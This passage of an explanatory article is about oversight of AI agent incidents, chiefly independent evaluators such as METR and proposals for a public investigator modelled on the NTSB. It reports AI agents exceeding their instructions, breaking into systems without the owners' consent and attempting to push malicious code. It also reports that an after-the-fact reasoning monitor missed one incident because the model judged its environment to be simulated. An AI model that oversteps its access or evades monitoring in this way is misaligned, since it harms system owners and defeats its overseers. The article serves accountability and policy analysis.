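The same reasoning would also have caused a new Anthropic monitor, which reads reasoning traces after the fact, to miss the Mythos 5 incident. In testing, the monitor caught the other incidents, but in this one it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. To its credit, Anthropic found all this itself, but its first account had gone uncorrected for more than a month.

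Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now look for the signs that the model ignored, without needing an agreement or a visit. At least for that incident, this is a better check than a report by any single investigator.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company is also in early talks with Hugging Face about acting as an evaluator. Сизов (2026) gives more of the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand,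 such as customer data and legal advice. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Those terms don't apply to everything METR has published about Anthropic since. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review under an older arrangement and note that they lacked the new access. METR's review of 5 November drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from it. Readers need to check the terms printed on each report, because some reports had a worse arrangement than the one announced. Both reviews concern Anthropic's risk reports, so they aren't results of the investigation into the four incidents.

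Outside review of the UK case has moved more slowly. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out a third-party review, with the scope still under discussion. The detailed findings since then have come from the two organisations most closely involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October alongside a report from AISI. Publishing together let readers compare the two accounts, but each organisation had some incentive to emphasise the other's part, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI left internet access open.

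### Proposals for a public investigator

Anthropic compares METR's new role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners. Some critics of METR's terms at OpenAI want a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, and a law requiring companies to submit to it after any incident above a set level of severity.

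In 2017, before today's agents existed, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate serious failures of automated systems. Two existing bodies have had parts of that job.

| Body | Can it compel a company to hand over records? | Who decides to investigate? | Who controls the published report? |
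|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Yes, by subpoena | The Board, under duties set by law | The Board |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | No | The government | The government |
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Yes | The Office | The Office, within confidentiality rules |
| METR at OpenAI | No | OpenAI, by invitation | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |

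The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest American precedent. Its members came from government and the security industry, and it relied on companies to cooperate. Its questions still led to at least one public correction. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email, and Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. The company later found that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but it took months to correct the post, doing so in March 2024 after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable.

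In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another large intrusion. So a public body, though independent of the company, may not be independent of the government. A law giving members fixed terms, like those of the transportation board's members, would offer some protection.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to source code. But it also enforces the rules, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. An engineer who explains a bad decision to the Office may be helping to build a case against the company. The transportation board can only recommend changes, not order them or fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits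 for damages. People talk to it partly because of these limits.

A more practical objection is that a public body would need computing power on the scale that OpenAI gave METR, and skilled staff who could earn far more at the companies they investigate. But the cost of both is small compared with what the leading developers spend, so a levy on those developers could cover it.

Speed is harder to fix, because the transportation board usually takes one to two years to complete a full investigation, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. METR published within a month. A public investigator could issue early findings, as the transportation board does within weeks of a crash, and determine the causes later. It would have to make the company preserve the model in the meantime, because OpenAI's research model was already unavailable to METR within weeks of the attack.

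Investigators would also have to choose which incidents to take on. Сизов counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two since late August, which is too many to investigate fully. One possible threshold is an agent breaking into a system whose owner had not agreed to the test. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the four incidents at Anthropic. It might have missed the UK institute's worst case, where a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code, so the threshold would need to include serious attempts.

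Another objection is that compulsion would make companies less open. OpenAI's researchers volunteered explanations to METR, but under a subpoena they might have answered through lawyers. That would be a real loss, but without compulsion, some incidents get no outside investigation because the company never invites one. Voluntary and compulsory systems can also coexist. Airlines run confidential reporting schemes for minor errors, while the transportation board keeps its powers to investigate crashes.

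The body would need better record-keeping rules than the current ones. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so the evidence usually exists before investigators need it. No law in the table requires a developer to keep an agent's raw reasoning trace, and a subpoena can't recover one that the company has already deleted.
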